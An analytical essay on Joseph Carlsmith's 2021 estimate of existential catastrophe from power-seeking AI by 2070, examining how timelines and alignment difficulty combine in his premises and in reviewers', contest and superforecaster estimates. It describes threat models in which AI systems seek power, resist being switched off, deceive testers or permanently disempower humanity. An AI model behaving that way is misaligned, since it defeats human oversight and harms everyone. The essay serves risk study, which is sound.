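# Does Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 mix timelines with alignment difficulty?

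## What Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate measures

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at roughly 5%. A year later he raised the figure to above 10%. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces the value of humanity's future, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. Both figures account for the chance that nobody will be able to build sufficiently advanced AI by 2070, in which case this catastrophe would not occur. A critic can therefore object that readers will take "5%" for a judgement about how dangerous advanced AI would be, when it is partly a judgement about how soon such AI will arrive. Whether the objection is fair depends on exactly what Carlsmith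 estimated.

Carlsmith's 5% is an unconditional probability rather than a conditional one. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that a pipe will burst this winter, and a 50% chance that the ceiling will be ruined if one does. The 50% is conditional, since it assumes the burst pipe. Multiplying the two gives 5%, the unconditional probability that a burst pipe ruins the ceiling this winter. A forecast of mild weather would lower the 10%, and therefore the 5%, but it wouldn't change the 50%, because the ceiling would be no stronger than before.

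### The systems he had in mind

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he labelled APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- **Advanced capabilities.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or business strategy, and persuasion.
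- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what power over people and over its surroundings would let it do.

A thermostat does not plan. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or prevented people from switching it off.

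Carlsmith chose these conditions because an argument about power applies when all of them hold. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner that understands this and has faulty objectives has a reason to acquire power and resist correction, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it.

Carlsmith defined APS systems broadly. They need not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less, and many smaller systems working together could count as one. He preferred to err on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might pose little threat, and he warned readers to bear this in mind when they set their probabilities. Including weaker systems makes it more likely that someone will build an APS system by 2070, but makes catastrophe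 less likely if someone does.

### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith reached his estimate by splitting the path to catastrophe into six premises and giving each a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability). The last column below shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise (all "by 2070") | Credence, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
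| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

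Carlsmith put 80% on incentives because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want done. He left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do those tasks instead.

Carlsmith found the premise about safe and unsafe systems, which is a claim about alignment difficulty, harder to judge. It counts a system as safe if it would not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually meets once deployed. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power this way under any circumstances, particularly with machine learning, where developers select systems for measurable behaviour and do not directly control or understand their objectives. He was much less sure that the premise's weaker standard would be so hard to meet. He thought that training hard against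 visible power-seeking might help a lot, that ordinary testing should expose many problems, and that liability and regulation give companies reasons not to deploy doubtful systems. He also noted that "50 years is a long time to make progress". He gave the premise a 40% probability after weighing these points against the chance that a system would deceive its testers and the chance that competition or carelessness would lead someone to deploy a system known to be risky.

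If alignment does prove difficult in this sense, Carlsmith thought costly failures fairly likely, and he gave a 65% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The disempowerment of everyone would be far more extreme, and he thought governments and companies might well react in time, so he gave a 40% chance that the failures would go that far. He admitted that he had thought rather little about the last premise.

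Every credence after the first assumes the premises above it. The 40% on alignment difficulty is therefore Carlsmith's probability that alignment is difficult if APS systems are feasible before 2070 and people have strong reasons to build them, rather than his overall probability. In the appendix to his report, he compressed the argument into three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to a little under 5%. His credence in the second premise, on alignment difficulty, fell from 40% to 35% because the shorter argument no longer assumes strong incentives. Carlsmith reasoned that without them, an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

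The 2070 deadline applies to every premise, not only the first. If developers learn to build APS systems in 2060 and those systems disempower humanity in 2075, the estimate does not include that catastrophe. Read strictly, the 40% on full disempowerment is a credence that it happens in the time left before 2070, which is only about two years if APS systems arrive in 2068.

The estimate also omits cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, and cases in which misaligned systems ruin the future without seeking power. Carlsmith regarded the product as a lower bound even on the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe, because one could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build an unsafe APS system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to build one. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, though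 he called the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

### The 65 percent and the year 2070

The critic's complaint applies most directly to the first credence, which Carlsmith argued for only briefly. He said at the outset that he would concentrate on the four middle premises. His discussion of timelines, meaning a person's probabilities for when a given level of AI arrives, consisted of a short list of other people's forecasts followed by his own number.

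One of the forecasts came from Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy. Her model uses the human brain as an anchor and extrapolates from trends in the scaling of machine learning. It put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%, where "transformative" means bringing about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median forecast in April 2021 was a 54% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. The third source was a 2017 survey of experts. Depending on the wording of the question, the median expert gave a probability above 30% or above 50% that by 2066 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet the same survey produced medians of 3% or 10% for the full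 automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith called these views "notably inconsistent" and did not want readers to put much weight on them.

None of these forecasts is about APS systems, and Carlsmith did not combine them with a formula. He wrote that the 65% came "centrally from my own subjective forecast", which was informed by Open Philanthropy's investigations and expert opinion but which he did not set out in the report. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under about 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him. The 65% is therefore best read as an informed person's judgement, which readers can replace without changing the structure of the rest of the argument. Carlsmith invited them to use their own number or choose a different milestone of AI progress.

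Carlsmith chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims proved right or wrong. Forecasting had little to do with the choice. He added that the main arguments do not depend on when the relevant systems appear, though timelines can matter in other ways, such as for how much we can learn from today's systems about the risky ones. This concedes a real point to the critic, because if the argument for danger holds whatever the date, an estimate of catastrophe by 2070 measures something besides the strength of that argument.

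Immediately after multiplying the probabilities of his premises, Carlsmith cautioned that the numbers were "*for 2070 in particular*" and would be higher for a later date, or conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced systems. He did not calculate how much higher they would be. The 5% estimate is in the abstract, but this caution comes near the end of a long report.

### How firmly he held the number

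Carlsmith did not hold his estimate very firmly. He gave figures because he thought they communicated better, and invited more useful disagreement, than a phrase like "significant risk". In a footnote to the updated edition of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he reported that putting low-end and high-end credences into the premises gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. Like the central estimate, the wider range is unconditional, so neither end measures how dangerous APS systems would be if people built them.

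He also listed ways the method could make the estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may give the later ones too little probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each added premise lowers the product. Carlsmith had other doubts that suggest the estimate may be too high. He generally suspected that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong, and he noted that the people he talked to most about the subject were friends and colleagues "*heavily* selected for being concerned". He tried to allow for these doubts, "hazily" by his own description.

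### Later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was now above 10%. This figure is also unconditional. He gave no new credences for the six premises, so it is unclear whether he had come to expect APS systems sooner or to think them more dangerous. If he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, the 2021 product would rise only to 7.9%, so some other credence must have risen too, unless he had become much more worried about scenarios outside the premises. Even that wouldn't show that he thought the systems more dangerous, because earlier arrival leaves more years before 2070 for things to go wrong, which could itself raise his credences in the later premises.

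The following spring, Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version of the argument less than half as long, written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In its conclusion, quoted in the announcement, he gave a "greater than 10%" chance that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity against its will. This estimate is also unconditional, but its deadline is the end of his life rather than 2070. He gave his view on timelines separately and without a percentage, saying it was more likely than not that creating and deploying powerful AI agents would become feasible within his lifetime.

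Carlsmith's figure from November 2025 is harder to classify. He published a long account of why he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, where he now works on the values of its Claude models. In it he wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. He gave no date and didn't say whether he was assuming that the companies succeed in building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, or was including the chance that they fail. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so we can't tell from it whether his number had risen since 2022. He did write that a year spent thinking through the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligence safe had left him more pessimistic about the danger.

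## Whether the estimate confuses timelines with alignment difficulty

A critic who says Carlsmith mixed timelines with alignment difficulty could be making any of three complaints, each of which needs its own answer. The critic could mean that the headline figure doesn't show how much timelines and alignment difficulty each contribute, that Carlsmith blurred the two when he set his credences, or that the date on which APS systems arrive still affects the later premises even though the first premise is supposed to account for it.

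### Different views behind the same number

Suppose two readers both estimate a 5.1% chance of catastrophe by 2070. One accepts all of Carlsmith's credences, which give a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by then and a 7.9% chance of catastrophe by that date if they do. The other gives only a 10% chance that APS systems become feasible, but a 51% chance of catastrophe if they do. The second reader considers APS systems more than six times as dangerous. If both learned only that APS systems would certainly be feasible by 2070, the first reader's estimate would rise to 7.9% and the second's to 51%.

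Readers can calculate the 7.9% from the numbers Carlsmith published in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, though he didn't state it himself. It is 5.1% divided by 65%, or equivalently the product of the last five credences. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of concealing the split, but people who have seen only the headline estimate can't do this calculation.

Real readers have disagreed in this way. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review a draft, and Carlsmith published their comments and a table of their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), adding more reviews later. The last column below is each person's overall estimate divided by their credence in feasible APS systems. It is approximate because some reviewers did not get their overall estimate by multiplying.

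| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070, given feasible APS systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | above 77% | above 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
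| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

One more reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave answers too ambiguous to divide.

The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer come close to the two imagined readers. Both put the overall risk at 2%. The engineer thought APS systems were very likely by 2070 but very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while Wallace doubted that they would come by then but thought the risk was considerable if they did. Wallace's headline figure is less than half of Carlsmith's, but his conditional figure is two and a half times Carlsmith's. Ranking the reviewers by headline figure would therefore reflect his relatively low concern about the years to 2070 but not his relatively high concern about APS systems.

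For most of the reviewers, though, timelines explain little of the disagreement. Their credences on timelines vary ninefold, from 10% to 90%, while the figures in the last column vary roughly seventyfold, from 1.3% to above 90%. The second range excludes Thorstad's figure, which is tens of thousands of times lower than the next lowest.

The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he assigned credences of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version of the argument. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's timelines and changed nothing else, his 5.1% estimate would rise only to 6.7%. If he kept his own timelines and adopted Soares's other two credences, it would rise to about 59%.

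Soares's estimates imply a 23% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070. Of those 23 percentage points, 15 come from the chance that the systems don't arrive by then. Soares wrote that most of the hope came from our having more time than he expected. Timelines therefore explain most of why his estimate of catastrophe is below 100%, though they explain little of the difference between his estimate and Carlsmith's.

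The company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, to review Carlsmith's report. He described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Together, the forecasters put 80% on APS systems by 2070, which is more than he did, but only 1% on catastrophe. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about a 1.25% chance of catastrophe if APS systems are built by then, a sixth of Carlsmith's equivalent figure. Their estimate of catastrophe was lower than his even though their timelines were shorter.

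### Alignment difficulty as a separate premise

Carlsmith separated timelines from alignment difficulty when he set his credences. His 40% on alignment difficulty assumes that APS systems are feasible, so someone who lowers the timelines credence from 65% to 10% has no arithmetical reason to change the 40%.

Restatements of the argument can easily drop the conditions on its premises. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out the same six premises but treats them as unconditional claims, as he acknowledges in a footnote. This doesn't affect his own argument, which is that certain mathematical results give the premises too little support, and he doesn't multiply any probabilities. But a reader who wanted to put numbers on his version might take the alignment premise to mean that by 2070 people will be able to build APS systems and will find safe ones much harder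 to build. On Carlsmith's credences in the three-premise version, the probability of that is 65% times 35%, or about 23%. Someone with longer timelines would give the premise a lower probability without being more hopeful about alignment, which is the confusion the critic has in mind. Multiplying the 23% by the 65% for timelines would then count the doubt about timelines twice.

The 7.9% that remains after dividing out timelines combines alignment difficulty with whether people have reasons to build APS systems, how much damage unsafe ones do, whether anyone stops them, and how bad the outcome is. If Carlsmith became certain that alignment was difficult in his sense, the 7.9% would rise to only about 20%. His later credences already assume that alignment is difficult, and they still leave a good chance that people prevent a catastrophe.

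The engineer was more confident than Wallace that alignment would be hard, but the engineer's conditional risk was about a ninth of Wallace's. The engineer gave alignment difficulty 80%, twice Carlsmith's credence, but saw only a 10% chance that the resulting failures would do a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace gave alignment difficulty only 30%, but saw a 95% chance of damage of that size and a 75% chance that it would grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

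Even the premise about alignment difficulty isn't purely technical, since it compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would be tempted to deploy. Soares gave a premise of this kind a 95% probability. He thought alignment would be too hard to finish in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, though he didn't expect it to be harder than anything humanity had ever attempted. He also expected developers under pressure to deploy systems that didn't look especially safe.

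*A model based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument built by the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Several participants in a workshop on the model wanted to split the alignment premise into how likely developers are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to create aligned ones. The split would give readers a number closer to an estimate of the technical problem alone than either the 40% or the 7.9%.

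A person's views on timelines and alignment can still depend on each other. Wallace suspected that learning how to build APS systems at all is closely connected with learning to understand their goals. Anyone who agrees has reason to expect such systems later and to expect their builders to understand them better. Carlsmith's method allows for this view, because a person who holds it can assign a lower credence to alignment being difficult, given that APS systems are feasible.

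### Dates inside the later premises

The critic's objection is stronger when it concerns the date the systems arrive. Carlsmith's first premise covers only whether APS systems become feasible by 2070, but the risk from them also depends on the year. Systems that arrive late have little time to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, while an early arrival leaves less time for the safety research in which Carlsmith put some hope. Carlsmith also asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070. According to Rob Bensinger's summary in the published comments, Soares replied that his odds would be much better.

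Carlsmith also told Soares that how easy alignment is, as a fact about the world, seems largely uncorrelated with timelines. This can be consistent with putting hope in decades of research, because the problem may be equally hard whatever the date while researchers solve more of it over time. Carlsmith's premise depends on how much they have solved, because it compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build once people know how to build them.

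An invented example shows how much the arrival date can matter. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if APS systems arrive before 2040, and 5% if they arrive between 2040 and 2070. She then changes her mind about when the systems will arrive, but keeps these two figures the same.

| | Arrival before 2040 | Arrival 2040 to 2070 | Unconditional estimate | Conditional estimate |
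|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 15% | 50% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Later | 60% | 35% | 13.8% | 14.5% |

At first, early arrival contributes 3 percentage points of risk (15% times 20%) and late arrival contributes 2.5 (50% times 5%), for an unconditional estimate of 5.5%. Dividing by the 65% chance that the systems arrive by 2070 gives a conditional estimate of 8.5%. Later, the same steps give an unconditional estimate of 13.8% and a conditional one of 14.5%. Her conditional estimate has risen by six points, although she thinks systems arriving in either period are exactly as dangerous as before. If the total chance of arrival had risen from 65% to 95% while early and late arrival kept their shares of it, the conditional estimate would have stayed at 8.5% and the unconditional one would have risen only to 8.0%. The rest of the unconditional estimate's rise to 13.8% comes from her expecting the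 systems sooner.

More generally, divide the years to 2070 into periods. Let p be the probability that the systems arrive in a given period, and r the probability of catastrophe by 2070 if they do. The unconditional estimate is the sum of p times r over all the periods, and the conditional estimate is:

(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + …)

This is an average of the risks for different arrival dates, weighted by a person's timelines. The conditional estimate is independent of timelines only if r is the same for every period. Dividing by 65% therefore accounts for the chance that the systems don't arrive, but the result still depends on when a person expects them to arrive if they do.

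Part of the remaining effect of timelines comes from the deadline itself. As the arrival date approaches 2070, r falls towards zero, however dangerous the systems are. A forecaster could avoid this by asking about catastrophe within, say, 20 years of arrival. The effect of research time would remain, and it should, because if systems that arrive early are more dangerous, evidence of early arrival is also evidence of greater danger. For similar reasons, a reader who replaces 2070 with another year can't adjust only the first credence. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* tells users to choose a time frame before estimating any of the six premises, and to expect higher estimates for longer time frames.

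The same arithmetic limits what readers can infer from Carlsmith's increase to above 10% in 2022. Near-certainty about the first premise could explain the increase only if the total also included the one or two points that he would have added for scenarios outside the premises. A total of 7.1%, scaled up in the same proportion, comes to about 11%. Otherwise something else changed, and it could have been either of the things that the critic wants to separate. Carlsmith might have brought his expected dates forward, which more than doubled the total in the invented example. Or he might have kept his timelines and raised his credence in full disempowerment. He had told Soares that he was thinking of revising that credence, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be more likely to end in disempowerment than he had allowed. Doubling it from 40% to 80% would raise the product to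 10.3%. Readers can't repeat the division they did for the 5% on the newer figure without new credences from him.

### The multiple-stage objection

Another criticism concerns a worry that Carlsmith himself raised, that multiplying many credences can give too low an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The multiple stage fallacy* (2016) was the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which implies an overall chance of under 2%. Once Trump had got through the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%. In the passage that Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the first problem Yudkowsky lists is the failure to condition on earlier stages. To judge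 the fifth stage, Silver needed to imagine that Trump had already passed four and consider what he would then believe about Trump.

Soares argued against Carlsmith that forecasters who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step of an n-step argument will tend towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Some of the reviewers' numbers fit this objection. Soares's own quick credences gave 77% with three premises but 69% with six. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, although his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' median credences multiply to about 0.2%, compared with their collective estimate of 1%. This is weaker evidence, because a product of medians need not match the product of any one person's credences.

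Soares's objection has only a little to do with timelines. Carlsmith's timelines premise comes first, so a failure to assume earlier premises can't distort its probability, though a reluctance to give high probabilities still could. The distortion would mainly affect the other five probabilities, and therefore their product, 7.9%. If Soares is right, the 5% estimate is too low for a reason mostly unrelated to timelines, and dividing it by 65% doesn't correct the error.

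Yudkowsky's later criticism of the 5% wasn't about its timelines either. In a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), he called it a "Multiple Stage Fallacy risk estimate" and mocked it for including only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith's 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a more demanding claim, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction when other commenters pointed this out. Raising that credence to 100% would increase the product only to 6.4%. The timelines forecast Yudkowsky attacked in the same comment was Open Philanthropy's brain-based one.

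Carlsmith agreed with Soares that passing the early stages of an argument can be evidence about the later ones. But he thought some claims do require several separate things to happen, and that the skill is in working out how many. He replied that the argument about AI has at least two steps: "AI needs to happen, and we need to all die as a result." He was inclined to think three was about the minimum, with the difficulty of alignment in between, because reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely separate reasons.

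This is a convincing defence of the timelines step. Whether APS systems will exist by 2070 is a different question from what they would do, and a critic can't divide out the probability of the first if both are merged into a single estimate. It is less clear how much the arrival of APS systems should change a person's mind about their danger. Carlsmith saw one way it might, which is by providing evidence that "Eliezer is right about stuff". If the systems came as early as Yudkowsky has suggested, that would be some reason to trust his other views, including his pessimism about alignment. Carlsmith sketched a two-step argument for Soares along these lines, in which one first estimates how likely AGI is by 2070, and then how likely Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are to be right about the chance of doom if it comes by then.

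## What contests and forecasters found by asking the conditional question

Much as Carlsmith had in his two-step sketch for Soares, two prize contests split the problem into when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is if it arrives by 2070. Two groups of superforecasters have also given both conditional and unconditional estimates, so we can compare them.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker funded with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed three propositions. The first was that, if AGI is developed by 2070, humanity "will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because it loses control of AGI. The other two concerned only timelines.

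| Proposition | Current probability | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

Anyone whose analysis moved a probability to one of its thresholds would receive $500,000. The largest prizes were for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. Nick Beckstead meant the probabilities as his own fair betting odds, not necessarily those of the rest of the fund's team.

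Beckstead was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis and found the probabilities Carlsmith gave the premises "pretty reasonable", though he thought the bottom line was "perhaps somewhat low". He said he would probably change his mind if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower. The announcement also named Carlsmith's report among earlier works that would have earned a $200,000 prize as the standard reference on one of the questions.

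FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy had announced its plans in November 2022, and it opened the contest the following March. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition. The rules, published by Open Philanthropy (2023), required each essay to address one of two questions:

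1. What is the probability of AGI by January 1, 2043?
2. If AGI is developed by 2070, what is the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control over an AGI system?

The prizes were much smaller, at $225,000 for six essays. An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays 67% on whether they raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs and 33% on whether they clarified the concepts involved. The panel's own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question, about timelines, and from about 5% to 50% on the second, about danger. The highest answer was about four and a half times the lowest on timelines and about ten times on danger. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 can't explain the wider spread on danger, because that question assumes that it does.

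*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winners from 135 entries. Judging by their titles, one was about timelines and five were about danger. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for arguing that financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI, aligned or unaligned, in the next 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its alignment does not keep up with.

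David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won the second prizes. Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training while holding other goals, below 1%. Freitas-Groff estimated starting probabilities for an AGI takeover from classes of comparable events. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes, Cohen for arguing that training AI to imitate people is probably safe and Bates for reworking Carlsmith's premises statistically.

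At least four of the five essays on danger argued that the risk is lower or disputed a reason for expecting danger. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. Schukraft warned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. He gave no revised probabilities for the panel, so we can't tell how much the essays changed the judges' estimates.

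### Why dividing by 65 percent does not answer the contest question

Beckstead's 15% and the 7.9% found by dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by 65% rest on different assumptions and differ in which catastrophes they count. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that Beckstead thought the systems were about twice as dangerous.

The contests assume that somebody has built AGI, while Carlsmith's first premise is only that people could afford to build APS systems, some of which might be much weaker than AGI. Assuming that AGI exists also settles much of his second premise, since somebody evidently had reasons to build it. Dividing his overall estimate by the product of his first two credences (65% times 80%, or 52%) gives 9.9%. That isn't quite right either, because AGI might take the form of many specialised tools that don't plan as an APS system does.

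The Future Fund's definition of AGI pushes up the answer to its conditional question. The definition covers a world in which AI can do any job for $25 an hour or less, and any AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. It also covers AI that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's potential, whatever happens to economic growth. An AI too limited to replace most workers would therefore count as AGI if it caused such a catastrophe, but not if it were harmless. The effect is probably small, since few people expect such limited systems to cause a catastrophe on that scale.

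The contests also set no deadline for the catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith counted only catastrophes by 2070. A would-be entrant, commenting on the forum version of the rules from Open Philanthropy (2023), pointed out that the words "will suffer" leave the timeframe open. The entrant planned to count catastrophes up to the end of the century, and doubted that the judges cared about an AGI that went wrong in 2500. An organiser told another commenter that it was debatable whether failing to make good use of the universe's resources would be an existential catastrophe, and that entrants could concentrate on clearer cases such as extinction or dystopia. Two entrants who agreed about what AGI would do could therefore still give different probabilities.

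The missing deadline also causes trouble for anyone converting in the other direction. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up a large forecasting tournament for the Forecasting Research Institute, turned Beckstead's numbers into an unconditional estimate. She assumed that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100. The year 2070 is 27 years into that 57-year period, so:

20% + (27 ÷ 57) × 40% = 38.95%

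38.95% × 15% = 5.8%

The straight line is a fair approximation. Beckstead described his distribution as sloping steadily downwards, with about twice as much weight on years near the present as on years near 2100. That shape gives about a 41% chance of AGI by 2070 and a final answer of 6.2%.

Hadshar mislabeled the 5.8% as the probability of a catastrophe by 2070. Beckstead's 15% has no deadline, so the product, 5.8%, is the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to a catastrophe at any time afterwards. If a third of those catastrophes happened after 2070, the probability of one by 2070 would be 3.9%. The closeness of the 5.8% to Carlsmith's 5.1% is therefore weak evidence of whether Beckstead and Carlsmith agreed.

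### Carlsmith's premises without the timelines

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates took more care over these differences. He searched two online forums for models of AI risk with a probability for every step, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. Carlsmith and his reviewers had answered a different question from the contest's, so Bates surveyed 42 people from the AGI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

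His survey dropped the timelines premise and added a step about misuse. The table compares the averages with Carlsmith's credences.

| Step, given AGI (survey) or feasible APS systems (Carlsmith) | Carlsmith | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build the systems | 80% | 97.2% |
| Alignment is difficult | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately directs AGI to catastrophic ends | no such step | 62.5% |
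| Serious failures | 65% | 85.1% |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 57.0% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 7.9% | 18.7% |

Bates added the misuse step because he thought Carlsmith had not separated AI that escapes control from AI that people misuse, but Carlsmith's fourth premise already requires systems to seek power in unintended ways. Without the extra step, the survey averages multiply to about 30%. The respondents were more worried than Carlsmith at every shared step except the last, so leaving out timelines doesn't fully explain their higher total. When Bates asked them directly for the overall probability, the average was 23.2%.

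Even this survey didn't quite match the contest question, because it was conditional on somebody inventing AGI, but not on this happening by 2070. Seven respondents expected AGI after 2070 and three expected it in 2070. Bates kept all ten because their answers did not differ significantly from the rest.

Bates also made a rough conversion of Carlsmith's and the reviewers' numbers. He set the timelines premise to 100%, multiplied the odds on every other premise by 1.5, and got about the Future Fund's 15%. Applied to Carlsmith's credences alone, the same method gives 15.2%, with alignment difficulty and disempowerment each rising from 40% to 50%. Bates admitted that the factor of 1.5 had no justification. But the exercise shows that removing timelines closes less than a third of the gap between 5.1% and 15%, and that fairly small increases in the other credences close the rest.

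The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate how likely we are to be alone in the universe. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, while about one in 20 were 50% or higher. One very low answer makes a product tiny, however high the other answers are. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the products, a kind of average that very low values affect strongly.

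This shows how the respondents disagree, but 1.6% is the wrong answer to the contest's question. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 37% should bet as though it were 19%, the ordinary average, rather than 6%, the geometric mean. Because Bates drew the answers to each step independently, the ordinary average of his products must be close to 18.7%. The Future Fund had defined its probabilities as fair betting odds, and Bates conceded that one could dispute whether 1.6% represents such odds.

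### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Beckstead, Carlsmith and Bates's respondents are different people who answered different questions, so comparing their estimates doesn't isolate the effect of the question. Good Judgment's superforecasters answered both kinds of question. Open Philanthropy paid the company $231,000 for their review of Carlsmith's report and for forecasts about AGI. In September 2022, the 21 reviewers, ten of them classed as AI experts, first worked through Carlsmith's premises separately. Good Judgment then put all the questions on a platform where these and other superforecasters could argue and revise their answers. After final revisions in May 2023, it took the median of the forecasts.

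| Question | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 80% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2070, on Carlsmith's argument | 1% |
| AGI by 2043 | 12% |
| AGI by 2070 | 40% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% |
| Catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 6% |

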